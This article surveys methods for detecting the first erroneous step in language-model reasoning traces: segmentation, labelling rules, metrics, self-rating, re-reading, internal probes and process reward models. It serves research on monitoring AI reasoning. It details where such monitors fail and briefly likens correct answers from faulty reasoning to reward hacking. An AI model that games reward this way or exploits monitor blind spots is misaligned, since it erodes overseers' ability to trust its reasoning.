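# Step-by-step error detection in AI reasoning traces, for monitoring and for correction

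## Reasoning traces, errors in them, and what a flag can be used for

Many language models write out their working before they give an answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Step-by-step error detection means reading a trace one step at a time and identifying the step where the reasoning first goes wrong. The detector can be the model that wrote the trace, a second model trained for the job, a general model given a suitable prompt, or a formal checker such as a computer algebra system. A flag is a detector's verdict that a particular step is wrong.

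In ordinary use there is no answer key, and the reasoning trace is often the only evidence a user has about the answer, as Hegde points out in *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026). This is why people are interested in reading traces closely.

A small case comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. PaLM 2, a Google language model, had to put four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. It wrote five "thoughts", which come to this:

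1. The first letters are h (8th in the alphabet), p (16th), p (16th) and c (3rd).
2. So credulity comes first, then hypochlorite, then the two p-words in an order still to settle.
3. The second letters of the p-words are o (15th) for ponderosa and h (8th) for phone.
4. So phone comes before ponderosa, and the whole order is credulity, phone, ponderosa.
5. The answer is credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

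Thought 4 omits hypochlorite, Thought 5 includes it again without explanation, and the final answer is correct. Checking only the answer would miss this error, which is why Tyen and colleagues label the soundness of the trace and the correctness of the answer separately.

### Cutting a trace into steps

A step is a unit of a trace that a detector judges separately. Traces are easy to divide into steps when researchers control the format. Tyen and colleagues had the model stop at every new line, so each line is a step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026) asked three models for physics solutions in numbered steps, with one logical operation per step.

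Free-running text is harder to divide into steps. Most published work splits it at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this choice because paragraph breaks often fall where the model turns to a new subgoal, but acknowledges that few people have tested it. Models also differ in how they use blank lines. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 maths solutions in which experts marked the first error, they found that some solutions were split into fragments and others put several steps of logic into one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones so that each paragraph held a complete thought.

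With that remedy, a model may split the same text differently on a second run or alter the wording. Zheng and colleagues saw altered content in under 0.5% of cases and discarded solutions whose final answer had changed. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a stricter instruction that the pieces, joined in order, must reproduce the original exactly. It also covers text after the answer, because models often state an answer and then keep checking it.

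How a trace is divided into steps affects what a detector can find. Thought 4 correctly claims that "phone" precedes "ponderosa", but its second claim is wrong. Splitting the two claims into separate steps would isolate the error. If Thoughts 3 and 4 formed one step, a flag would also cover the correct letter lookup in Thought 3, and a repair would discard that lookup.

Dividing a trace into smaller steps creates more chances for a false alarm, however, because the detector judges each step. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 10% of sound five-step traces and 87% of sound hundred-step traces. Traces of over 100 steps are common in DeltaBench, a dataset of long traces, and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that many of their steps are trivial operations. A detector's score on five-line traces is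 therefore weak evidence of how it would do on these.

### The first error

The first error is the earliest step that is wrong in itself. In *ProcessBench*, the task is to output the number of that step, or −1 if every step is sound. Under the usual labelling rule, a valid deduction from an earlier wrong value is not a new error. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that computes x = 2 when x should be 3. The algebra after it may be valid but still use the wrong number, so its correctness is debatable. If Thought 5 had answered "credulity, phone, ponderosa", the answer would have been wrong, but the first error would still be at Thought 4, because Thought 5 would only have copied it.

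Annotators for Tyen and colleagues stopped at the first error for this reason. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) also labelled steps only up to the first error, partly to limit labelling costs and partly to compare step labels fairly with final-answer labels.

Other datasets treat the later steps differently. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. They then marked that step and everything after it as incorrect, since their label records whether the steps *so far* are correct. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) gives a step that rests on a wrong premise its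 own label, "accumulation error". So a detector might learn to give the same copied Thought 5 no label, "incorrect" or "accumulation error", depending on its training data. A detector's own errors can also propagate. In *When the Chain Breaks*, 44% of one detector's false positives arose because it misjudged a few early steps and then flagged many of the steps that followed.

In a long trace, a model may try an approach, find it inadequate and drop it. Yeadon and colleagues do not count this as an error, but they do count a false claim made along the way, even if the model later repairs it. They identify the first error regardless of which mistake caused the wrong answer. If step 2 gives a height as 2R where the problem has R, and a separate slip in step 7 determines the wrong answer, the first error is still step 2.

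The dropped word is a borderline case under rules like these. Credulity, phone and ponderosa are in the right order, and the fault is an omission. Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions and justifications as errors, but Yeadon and colleagues require a false assertion. Thought 4 counts as an error under their definition only if it is read as a claim to have merged everything from Thoughts 2 and 3. That seems the natural reading, though others are possible.

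Annotators hardly disagree about errors in word-sorting traces. Tyen and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. Annotators disagree more on hard physics problems. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but 43% of the time on the exact step. Some of a detector's apparent failures to find the right step will therefore reflect disagreement among the people who made the labels.

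### Kinds of error

Published lists of error types only partly overlap. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) has eight categories, *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) has five, and *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) groups most errors under false premises and false rules. Six types cover most of the errors in these lists.

| Kind | What goes wrong | How it could look in word sorting |
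|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | A slip in arithmetic, algebra or lookup inside a sound plan | Giving h as the ninth letter |
| False premise | The step starts from something untrue | Assuming that p comes before h in the alphabet |
| Misread question | The model solves a different problem | Sorting from z to a |
| Invalid inference | The conclusion does not follow, even if it happens to be true | "Credulity and phone both precede ponderosa, so credulity precedes phone" |
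| Wrong plan | The method cannot give the answer, however carefully the model applies it | Ordering the words by their last letters |
| Missing step | A necessary piece of work is absent | Never comparing the second letters of the p-words |

The error types overlap. The dropped word is closest to the type in the last row, but it could also be called an invalid inference. Zheng and colleagues did not ask their annotators to name error types, and Yeadon and colleagues stopped asking after their pilot because three quarters of the answers fell into two categories.

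The kind of error still matters, because only some errors can be seen in the text. Hegde sorted 1,068 wrong solutions that LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta, gave to grade-school word problems. Wrong plans made up 23.8% and misread questions 23.7%, against 12.7% for computation errors and 10.7% for a missing intermediate result. In one problem from the test set, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which makes $18. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, doubled the result and answered $82. Every equation it wrote is true, so an arithmetic checker would flag nothing. The model is weak by current standards and a stronger one will fail in other proportions, but an arithmetic checker will miss a bad plan from any model if the equations are correct.

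### Three uses of a flag

A flag can warn an overseer, which may be a person or another program. The overseer can then reject the answer, look closer or let it pass. Much of the flag's value is in showing that something is wrong; giving the location mostly saves reading time. A flag on Thought 4 would be correct, but the answer would still be fine, so the flag would be a nuisance to an overseer that needs only a correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues, however, compare a right answer from bad reasoning with reward hacking, in which a system produces an acceptable output by an unacceptable route.

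A flag can also trigger a repair while the model is answering. In backtracking, the system keeps Thoughts 1 to 3, discards the rest, and has the model write a new Thought 4 and continue from there. The location of the flag matters a great deal here, because a cut after the true error leaves the error in place. Repair can also do harm, because the word-sorting answer was already right and a new attempt could be wrong. Hegde studied a less precise version, in which a flag on the whole trace sends the model back to try the question again.

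The third use is training. Uesato and colleagues had a model propose many candidates for each next step, kept the one that a trained scorer, called a process reward model (PRM), rated highest, and then trained the model on the results. A mistaken flag in monitoring wastes someone's time on one trace, but in training, a scorer that regularly gives high scores to a certain kind of bad step trains the model to write more of them.

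### Measuring a detector

Hegde's detector gave one verdict per trace on 1,319 test questions. Here, a trace is "wrong" if its final answer was wrong, which is an adequate proxy for the trace containing an error.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 473 | 67 | 540 |
| Not flagged | 479 | 300 | 779 |
| Total | 952 | 367 | 1,319 |

The common measures are different fractions of these counts.

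| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all traces that are wrong | 952 / 1,319 = 72% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of wrong traces that the detector flags | 473 / 952 = 50% |
| Precision | Share of flags that fall on wrong traces | 473 / 540 = 88% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of right traces that the detector flags | 67 / 367 = 18% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low | 63% |

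The 88% precision is less impressive given the base rate, since a detector that flagged every trace would have a precision of 72% and perfect recall. If the same detector were used on a better model, one that is wrong on 10% of questions, and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 23%, so about three in four flags would be false.

Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the cutoff above which a score counts as a flag. A lower cutoff catches more errors but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all possible cutoffs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trace scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Hegde's detector reached 0.741, which can't be calculated from the four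 counts alone.

None of these measures depends on where the detector locates the error. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the 473 correct flags also named the right step. Localisation accuracy is the share of all traces in which the detector names the right first error or correctly reports none, so it would be (200 + 300) / 1,319, or 38%. Yeadon and colleagues leave out the sound traces, which would give 200 / 952, or 21%. Zheng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of that 21% and the 82% of sound traces that the detector correctly passed. They call the result, 33%, F1, although the ordinary F1 for the same detector is 63%. Anyone comparing published F1 scores has to check which of the two measures was used.

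### Where the question came from

Step-level feedback began as a way to train models. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, found in 2022 that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on the reasoning, but more of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. A year later Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, moved to harder competition problems and had people label each step positive, negative or, if it was ambiguous, neutral. They released about 800,000 of these labels as the dataset PRM800K. A scorer trained on step labels picked correct solutions from a large pool more reliably than one trained on final answers.

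Human labels are expensive, so it would help if models could find their own mistakes. Earlier work had treated self-correction as a single ability. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, describes splitting it into finding the mistake and correcting the output. The models of the time were much worse at finding mistakes. Recent evidence suggests that the difficulty persists, at least in small models. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open models of roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters rated their confidence in each step as they worked. At the step where they first went wrong, their average confidence was between 95% and 100%.

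## Models that check their own steps

A model can check its own steps in three ways. It can rate its confidence in each step as it writes, or it can re-read the finished steps in a fresh prompt. In the third way, a researcher with access to the model's internals looks for signs of error in its activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers, or in the probabilities it assigns to each word. The four overconfident small models used the first method.

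### Confidence ratings during writing

Some agent programs ask the model to rate its confidence as a percentage after every step and backtrack when the rating drops. This only works if the rating drops at mistakes. Theron (2026) tested whether it does in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). After each step, the models rated how likely that step was to be correct on its own and how likely it was that every step so far was correct (the "on-track" rating). They made 15,200 attempts, eight per problem, at grade-school word problems and competition problems of medium difficulty.

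Theron kept the problems that a model solved on 15% to 85% of its attempts, which left 3,873 well-formed traces. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first error in each trace, with access to a reference solution but not to the ratings. After Theron dropped 35 traces with inconsistent labels, 2,017 contained an error and 1,821 did not. The labels look good enough for the purpose. Opus named the exact step on 85 of 100 *ProcessBench* traces with known errors, and it agreed with Theron's blind reading on 28 of 30 traces.

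| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Mean on-track rating at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Mean on-track rating in sound traces | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Rating falls 10 points or more at the first error | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Same fall at matched sound steps | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
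| AUROC, step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |
| AUROC, on-track rating, all steps pooled | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.502 |
| AUROC, on-track rating, within position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

A program that flagged an error only when a model's rating fell by ten points would miss more than 90% of the errors in every model. Only Llama's ratings change noticeably at mistakes, and even they fall that far only about twice as often at an error as at a comparable correct step.

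The two ratings are also inconsistent with each other. A model that is 95% sure of each of ten steps, given that the earlier ones are right, should be about 60% sure that all ten are right. The on-track ratings barely reflected this accumulated doubt. At the first error, they were within half a point of the single-step ratings in every model, so the models seem to have given the same number for both.

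A detector that ignores the text and scores each step by its position in the trace can reach an AUROC of about 0.7 on this task. Theron counts every step from the first error onwards as off-track, since the trace as a whole has gone wrong by then, so off-track steps tend to come late. For example, in a pair of five-step traces, one sound and one with its first error at step 3, steps 3, 4 and 5 of the second trace are off-track and the other seven steps are on track. A randomly chosen off-track step has a higher number than a randomly chosen on-track step 79% of the time, counting ties as half. On the real traces the figure is 69% to 74%.

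If errors tend to come later in a trace, a rating that simply falls from step to step can score above chance without detecting them. Theron removes this effect by comparing steps only with others at the same position, then averaging across positions, with more weight on positions that have more steps. The resulting scores run from 0.500 to 0.561, at or barely above chance. The control raises Qwen's score, probably because Qwen's ratings tend to rise over the course of a sound trace, which hides some of the little signal there is.

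Phi-4 scored exactly 0.500 because it answered 100% almost every time, and a constant answer can't rank anything. Theron lists three possible explanations: the model may have some internal trace of the error that doesn't affect the percentage it gives, it may become committed to whatever it has just written, or models of this size may be unable to judge the steps.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. The natural control would be to show a model its own finished steps in a fresh prompt, without the ratings, and ask whether they are correct. Theron did not run this control or compare the ratings with token probabilities. The study is a single-author preprint, none of its four models is a reasoning model, and the largest contributed only 66 error traces from 25 problems. The evidence against using these percentages as flags is therefore strong for small instruction-tuned models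 but weak for larger ones. The models did respond to low ratings they hadn't produced themselves, correcting more errors when Theron substituted these for their own.

### Re-reading finished steps

The obvious way to re-read is to show the model the question and the steps so far, and ask whether the latest step is correct. *SelfCheck* (2023), an early attempt, argues that this plays to a weakness, because checking is a less common task than most in the text that models train on. It therefore turns most of the check into ordinary problem solving, in four stages:

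1. The model states what the step is trying to achieve.
2. It collects the parts of the question and the earlier steps that bear on that target.
3. It tries to reach the target again, using only what it collected.
4. It compares the new result with the original. A mismatch is evidence of an error.

For Thought 4 of the word-sorting trace, the target would be to merge the two partial orders in Thoughts 2 and 3. A fresh attempt that kept hypochlorite would not match the original, so the check would flag the step. The check takes the earlier steps as given, so a step that only copies an earlier mistake should pass, which fits the usual rule for first errors. The comparison is the weak point, because a model that misreads a question once may well misread it the same way again, and the two matching wrong results would then count as evidence that the step is right.

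A fresh prompt also changes who appears to have written the text, which affects how often models correct errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished reply, then let the model continue. The "self-correction blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate with the error in the reply to the success rate with the error in the user's message. For example, success rates of 21% and 60%, respectively, would give a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The errors ranged from trivial wrong answers to real mistakes in model-written solutions from PRM800K.

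Tsui planted the errors, so most of them are not mistakes the tested model would have made, and the results don't show that a model could catch most of its own errors if someone else had made them. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved those into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many they had the knowledge to catch, but it is the more relevant number for building a detector that relies on re-reading. Both figures count correct final answers after an error, so neither measures how often a model would identify the wrong step.

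Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common instruction-tuning datasets, the median example contains no correction markers such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces with corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. The tests were mathematical, but over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, which suggests that the training taught a habit of correction more than new knowledge.

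Experiments on the activations of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also show that who appears to have written an error affects whether a model corrects it. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between an error in the model's reply and the same error in the user's message. Subtracting this average while a model processed its own errors made it correct more of them, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that the various methods for training self-correction leave unanswered the more basic question of why writing a token makes its error harder to detect.

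### Writing in separate thoughts

Models can find errors in their own reasoning more easily if they write it as separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models produce one thought at a time, using the instruction "State your next reasoning step (one observation, calculation, or deduction)". After each thought the model stopped, and a program called it again with everything written so far. If the final answer was wrong, the same model received the thoughts as a numbered list and had to name the first bad one. In the comparison condition, the models wrote a continuous trace and then had to quote the passage where it went wrong.

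Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. They measured how often all the reasoning before the point a model identified as the mistake was sound, which they call a clean prefix. The models gave clean prefixes in about 60% to 80% of cases when the reasoning was divided into separate thoughts, against 30% to 45% when it was continuous text. In continuous text, they tended to choose a later point, at a consequence of the mistake. A model could guarantee a clean prefix by always choosing the first thought, but the larger models weren't doing that, since their choices clustered around the reference location.

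Three other models, rather than people, supplied that reference location. Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini each named the first error, and where they disagreed, Samanta and colleagues took the earliest. All three agreed on 51% of the traces with separate thoughts. The clean-prefix figures are therefore more useful for comparing the two ways of writing than for measuring accuracy. Even the comparison is not fully controlled, because choosing a number from a list is easier than quoting a passage. Some of the gain could come from the numbering, in which case splitting a finished trace into numbered parts would capture some of it without changing how the model writes.

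All of this assumes that somebody has already told the model its answer is wrong. In the tests of localisation, an answer key did so. When the models had to decide for themselves, they flagged 68.3% of wrong answers, along with 33.1% of right ones. Polling the model nine times mostly moved the cutoff:

| Rule for raising a flag | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 68.3% | 33.1% |
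| Any of nine checks objects | 94.6% | 69.1% |
| Most of nine checks object | 70.2% | 30.1% |
| All nine checks object | 34.7% | 5.4% |

Whichever rule they used, letting the model revise its flagged answers did more harm than good until they added a safeguard. With one check, revision made 10.9% of the originally correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the originally wrong ones. The safeguard restores the first answer whenever the revision loop ends without the model accepting a result. With this safeguard, the method produced a net gain.

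Tyen and colleagues concluded that models can't find their own reasoning errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, qualifies that conclusion. A model that is given the right format and told that an error exists can often locate it, but models remain poor at detecting whether there is an error at all. Larger models seem better at locating errors but not at detecting them, according to the paper's lay summary. Monitoring systems need detection most, since nobody tells them in advance which traces contain errors.

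### Training a model to tell good criticism from bad

If models are bad at judging their own steps partly because they rarely practise it, training might help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built such practice into the Critic-Discernment Game, described in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*. A "prover" model solves a problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without giving the solution. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The prover must decide whether to revise without knowing which critic it is facing.

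The rewards depend on the final answer. The prover earns the most when its answer starts right and stays right, and less when it changes a wrong answer to a right one. The helpful critic earns a reward when the prover's answer goes from wrong to right, and the misleading critic earns one when it goes from right to wrong. After each round, each model trains on its own successful episodes, and then they play again. The game needs an answer key for every problem, but no person has to label the steps.

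To test whether this improved error detection, Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B a solution and asked whether a particular step was correct. They used problems that the model usually solves, so a lack of mathematical knowledge was not the main obstacle. The step was wrong in half of the 400 test items and correct in the other half. GPT-4o had identified the wrong steps.

| | Word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) |
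|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the game | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy after the game | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| F1 before the game | 74.0% | 64.4% |
| F1 after the game | 76.9% | 71.4% |

Before training, the model judged single steps barely better than chance, even on competition problems that it could usually solve. The F1 scores overstate its ability, since giving every step the same verdict can yield an F1 of 67% on an evenly split test. Training raised accuracy by twelve points, but the model still misjudges about one step in three.

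The game accounts for only part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also trained the same model in the ordinary way, on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and this raised F1 on competition problems to 67.4%, or three of the seven points. Removing either critic gave results in between, at 68.9% and 69.7%. The misleading critic still seems to have helped. When Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned the model to check and revise its own work, the version trained with the game changed fewer than half as many right answers to wrong ones on word problems, while it corrected wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Most re-reading methods suffer from such false alarms, so this is the part of the result most worth trying to repeat on larger models.

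### Signals inside the model

Ratings and re-reading both depend on what the model writes. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's activations, instead of its text, to predict a label such as whether a step is wrong.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on the first step alone can predict whether the whole trace will succeed. The AUROC was 0.787 for Qwen2.5-3B (on only 89 cases, with a confidence interval from 0.634 to 0.840) and 0.686 for DS-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model "knows" from the first step how the trace will turn out. A simpler explanation is that the probe recognises hard problems. A hard problem makes failure more likely before the model has written anything false, so a first-step probe could do well without detecting any errors.

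Predicting that a trace will fail, even accurately, is different from finding a wrong step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes the first invalid step from the step that decides whether the model can still succeed. Finding the second requires letting the model continue from each point in the trace and checking which continuations succeed. These may be different steps, because a model can recover from a false statement or take a valid step that leads to a dead end. A detector that always judged validity correctly could therefore still miss the point after which the model could no longer succeed.

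*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough comparison for single steps. Its idea is that correct and faulty calculations should leave different patterns in the model's internal workings, much as working and buggy programs produce different execution logs. The researchers first replace some of the model's internal layers with "transcoders", which do approximately the same job with far fewer active units, many of them interpretable. For example, one unit might be active mainly for multiplication.

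For each reasoning step, the researchers then trace which units influenced the output and how strongly. This gives a graph running from the input words, through the active units, to the next word. They summarise the graph as a list of numbers, such as how many units are active and how densely they connect, and train a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the step is correct. They test the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B alongside simpler signals.

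| Signal (AUROC for single steps) | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| "Energy", from the raw scores behind the token probabilities | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Two-layer neural-network probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Computational graph | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

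The ordinary probes are near chance here, far below the 0.787 for predicting whole traces. The models and methods differ, so the gap is weak evidence by itself, but we would expect it if much of the trace-level signal reflected difficulty. Energy does better than either probe on arithmetic and word problems, and getting it from the model's output takes almost no extra computation.

The graph method performs best on every task, and its arithmetic score is impressive, but its results on word problems are less encouraging. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in word problems, the classifier would have to flag about 80% of the correct ones, compared with 37% in arithmetic. The labels may be part of the problem. A simple parser can check arithmetic, but Zhao and colleagues used a larger Llama model to label the word problems and checked a portion by hand.

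The patterns also transfer poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on word problems, below the energy baseline, and one trained on Boolean logic scored 0.444, which is worse than chance. Training on all three tasks together brought the word-problem score back up to 0.706, so one classifier can cover several kinds of error if it has seen examples of each. Needing those examples is a weakness in a monitor that has to catch unfamiliar mistakes. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for practical use and present it as a scientific instrument.

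Unlike the others, this method can identify units inside the model to adjust to correct an error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found that 5 + 9 is 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early, which led to 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained an unusually active unit that the researchers associated with multiplying. When they set that unit to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 to get 21 and went on to the right answer, 147. This is one hand-picked case, alongside a second in which strengthening a weak unit worked, but it suggests that the graph had captured part of the cause of the error and not just a symptom.

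### What "wait" shows

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before they answer, often write "Wait" or "Hmm" and then go back over their earlier steps. They appear to be catching their own mistakes, and Tsui offers some evidence that they are. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Qwen3-14B recovered from a planted error in its own text 84.3% of the time with its thinking mode on, compared with 11.7% with it off. For several reasoning models, the first word after the error was most often a correction marker.

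Tsui added "Wait" after the error in non-reasoning models, which cut their blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B with thinking off rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its score with thinking on. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In these runs, the word appeared before the models had detected anything, and it set off the check. A spontaneous "Wait" could work the same way, setting off a check out of habit whether or not anything is wrong.

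The number of markers also suggests that reconsidering is not a reliable sign of error. In OpenThoughts3, a training set of traces by reasoning models, the median trace contains 170 markers, and 99% of traces contain at least 14. Tsui's list of markers includes everyday words such as "But" and "No", so many of these don't signal reconsideration. Still, a typical trace is unlikely to contain anywhere near 170 errors, and an overseer who treated every marker as a flag would get many false alarms. Reconsidering is not a reliable sign of error in smaller models either. In Theron's experiment with overwritten ratings, low ratings also led models to recheck sound steps.

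Every trace in Tsui's tests contained an error, so those tests can't measure how often a model writes "Wait" after a correct step. A fair test would use traces with labelled steps and compare how often the model spontaneously writes "Wait" after an error and after a correct step at the same position. Without both rates, an overseer can infer from a "Wait" that the model is checking something, but the useful evidence is in what the model writes next.

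## Separate verifiers that check each step

Models are unreliable at finding their own errors, so many systems pass the trace to a separate verifier. These verifiers differ mainly in how much work they do before giving a verdict. Some return only a number for each step, some write out a check first, and some translate the step into executable code.

### Scoring models

A process reward model (PRM) takes a question and a trace divided into steps, and estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues had their PRM make this prediction as a single token after each step, so one pass over the trace produces all the probabilities. A user can then pick a cutoff, such as 0.5, and flag the first step whose probability falls below it.

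Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a trace with K steps, this is

−Σ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ], summed over i = 1 to K,

where rᵢ is the score for step i, and yᵢ is 1 if the label is "correct" and 0 if it is "wrong". Only one of the two terms is active for any step. A wrong step that scores 0.9 adds −ln 0.1, or 2.3, to the loss, while a wrong step that scores 0.2 adds only 0.22, so confident mistakes affect training most. The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) computes the loss only at the step boundaries and ignores every other token. It has three classes, to allow for neutral labels, but Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found little difference between two classes and three.

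Other PRMs learn from pairs of steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model to give the better step in each pair a higher score, using a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a PRM trained this way can rank steps, but its scores have no natural cutoff for flagging a step as wrong.

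Getting a single score for a whole trace requires combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate and independent. Peiyi Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score. If every step scores 0.95, the lowest score is 0.95 at any length, but the product falls to 0.006 over a hundred steps. A monitor that used the product with a fixed cutoff would therefore flag nearly every long trace.

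A scoring model gives no reason for its verdict, and it has little room to work through a difficult inference because it judges hard and easy steps alike in a single pass. It can also do badly on text unlike its training data. On competition problems, Peiyi Wang and colleagues used PRMs to choose among solutions written by fine-tuned LLaMA models. The PRM trained on their own labels chose better than one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. They attribute this to PRM800K's solutions having come from GPT-4 and to their own dataset being four times larger, but the comparison can't separate the two causes. They also found that a small PRM choosing among a larger model's solutions did worse than a simple majority vote over the answers, which is a problem for using small models to monitor strong ones.

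### Human labels

PRM800K contains 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. A negative label means the step is "incorrect or unreasonable", so a step can be labeled negative without being false. A neutral label means the step is subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. Users of the dataset can decide later whether to count neutral steps as correct or wrong.

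Lightman and colleagues asked human labellers to check solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current best process reward model (PRM). The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels were likely to be useful for training. Randomly chosen solutions would have wasted labelling effort on obvious mistakes. They retrained the PRM several times as labels came in. In a smaller experiment, with a large PRM in place of the human labellers, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

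This method also puts far more wrong solutions in the dataset than the model would normally produce. A PRM trained on it may therefore overestimate the chance of an error, so a user would do better to set the cutoff using a sample of ordinary traces than to rely on 0.5.

### Labels from rollouts

Peiyi Wang and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a second model, the "completer". Given the question and the steps up to and including the one being labelled, the completer generates several continuations, called rollouts, that each end in a final answer. A program compares these answers with the known correct one. The step's soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise.

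In the word problem about Janet's ducks, Janet has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four, and sells the remaining nine at $2 each, for $18. Here are three possible first steps, with invented rollout counts.

| First step | Valid? | Rollouts that reach $18 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs." | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| "She uses 3 + 4 = 8 eggs." | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
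| "Let n be the eggs she sells, so n + 3 + 4 = 16." | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is false, but two rollouts still reach the right answer because they subtract three and four from 16 separately instead of using the 8. The third step is valid, but this completer is bad at algebra and never reaches the right answer from it. The hard label is wrong for both steps. The soft label accurately estimates the probability that this completer will reach the right answer from a given step, rather than the step's validity. A better completer would give the third step a higher label, although the step would be no more valid.

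With more rollouts, the hard label is more likely to mark a false step as correct. If a false step leaves a 10% chance of success, at least one rollout succeeds 34% of the time with four rollouts, 57% with eight and almost always with 64. This fits a test by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, who labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Their hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as rollouts increased, but PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well. The team used hard labels and eight rollouts for the final dataset.

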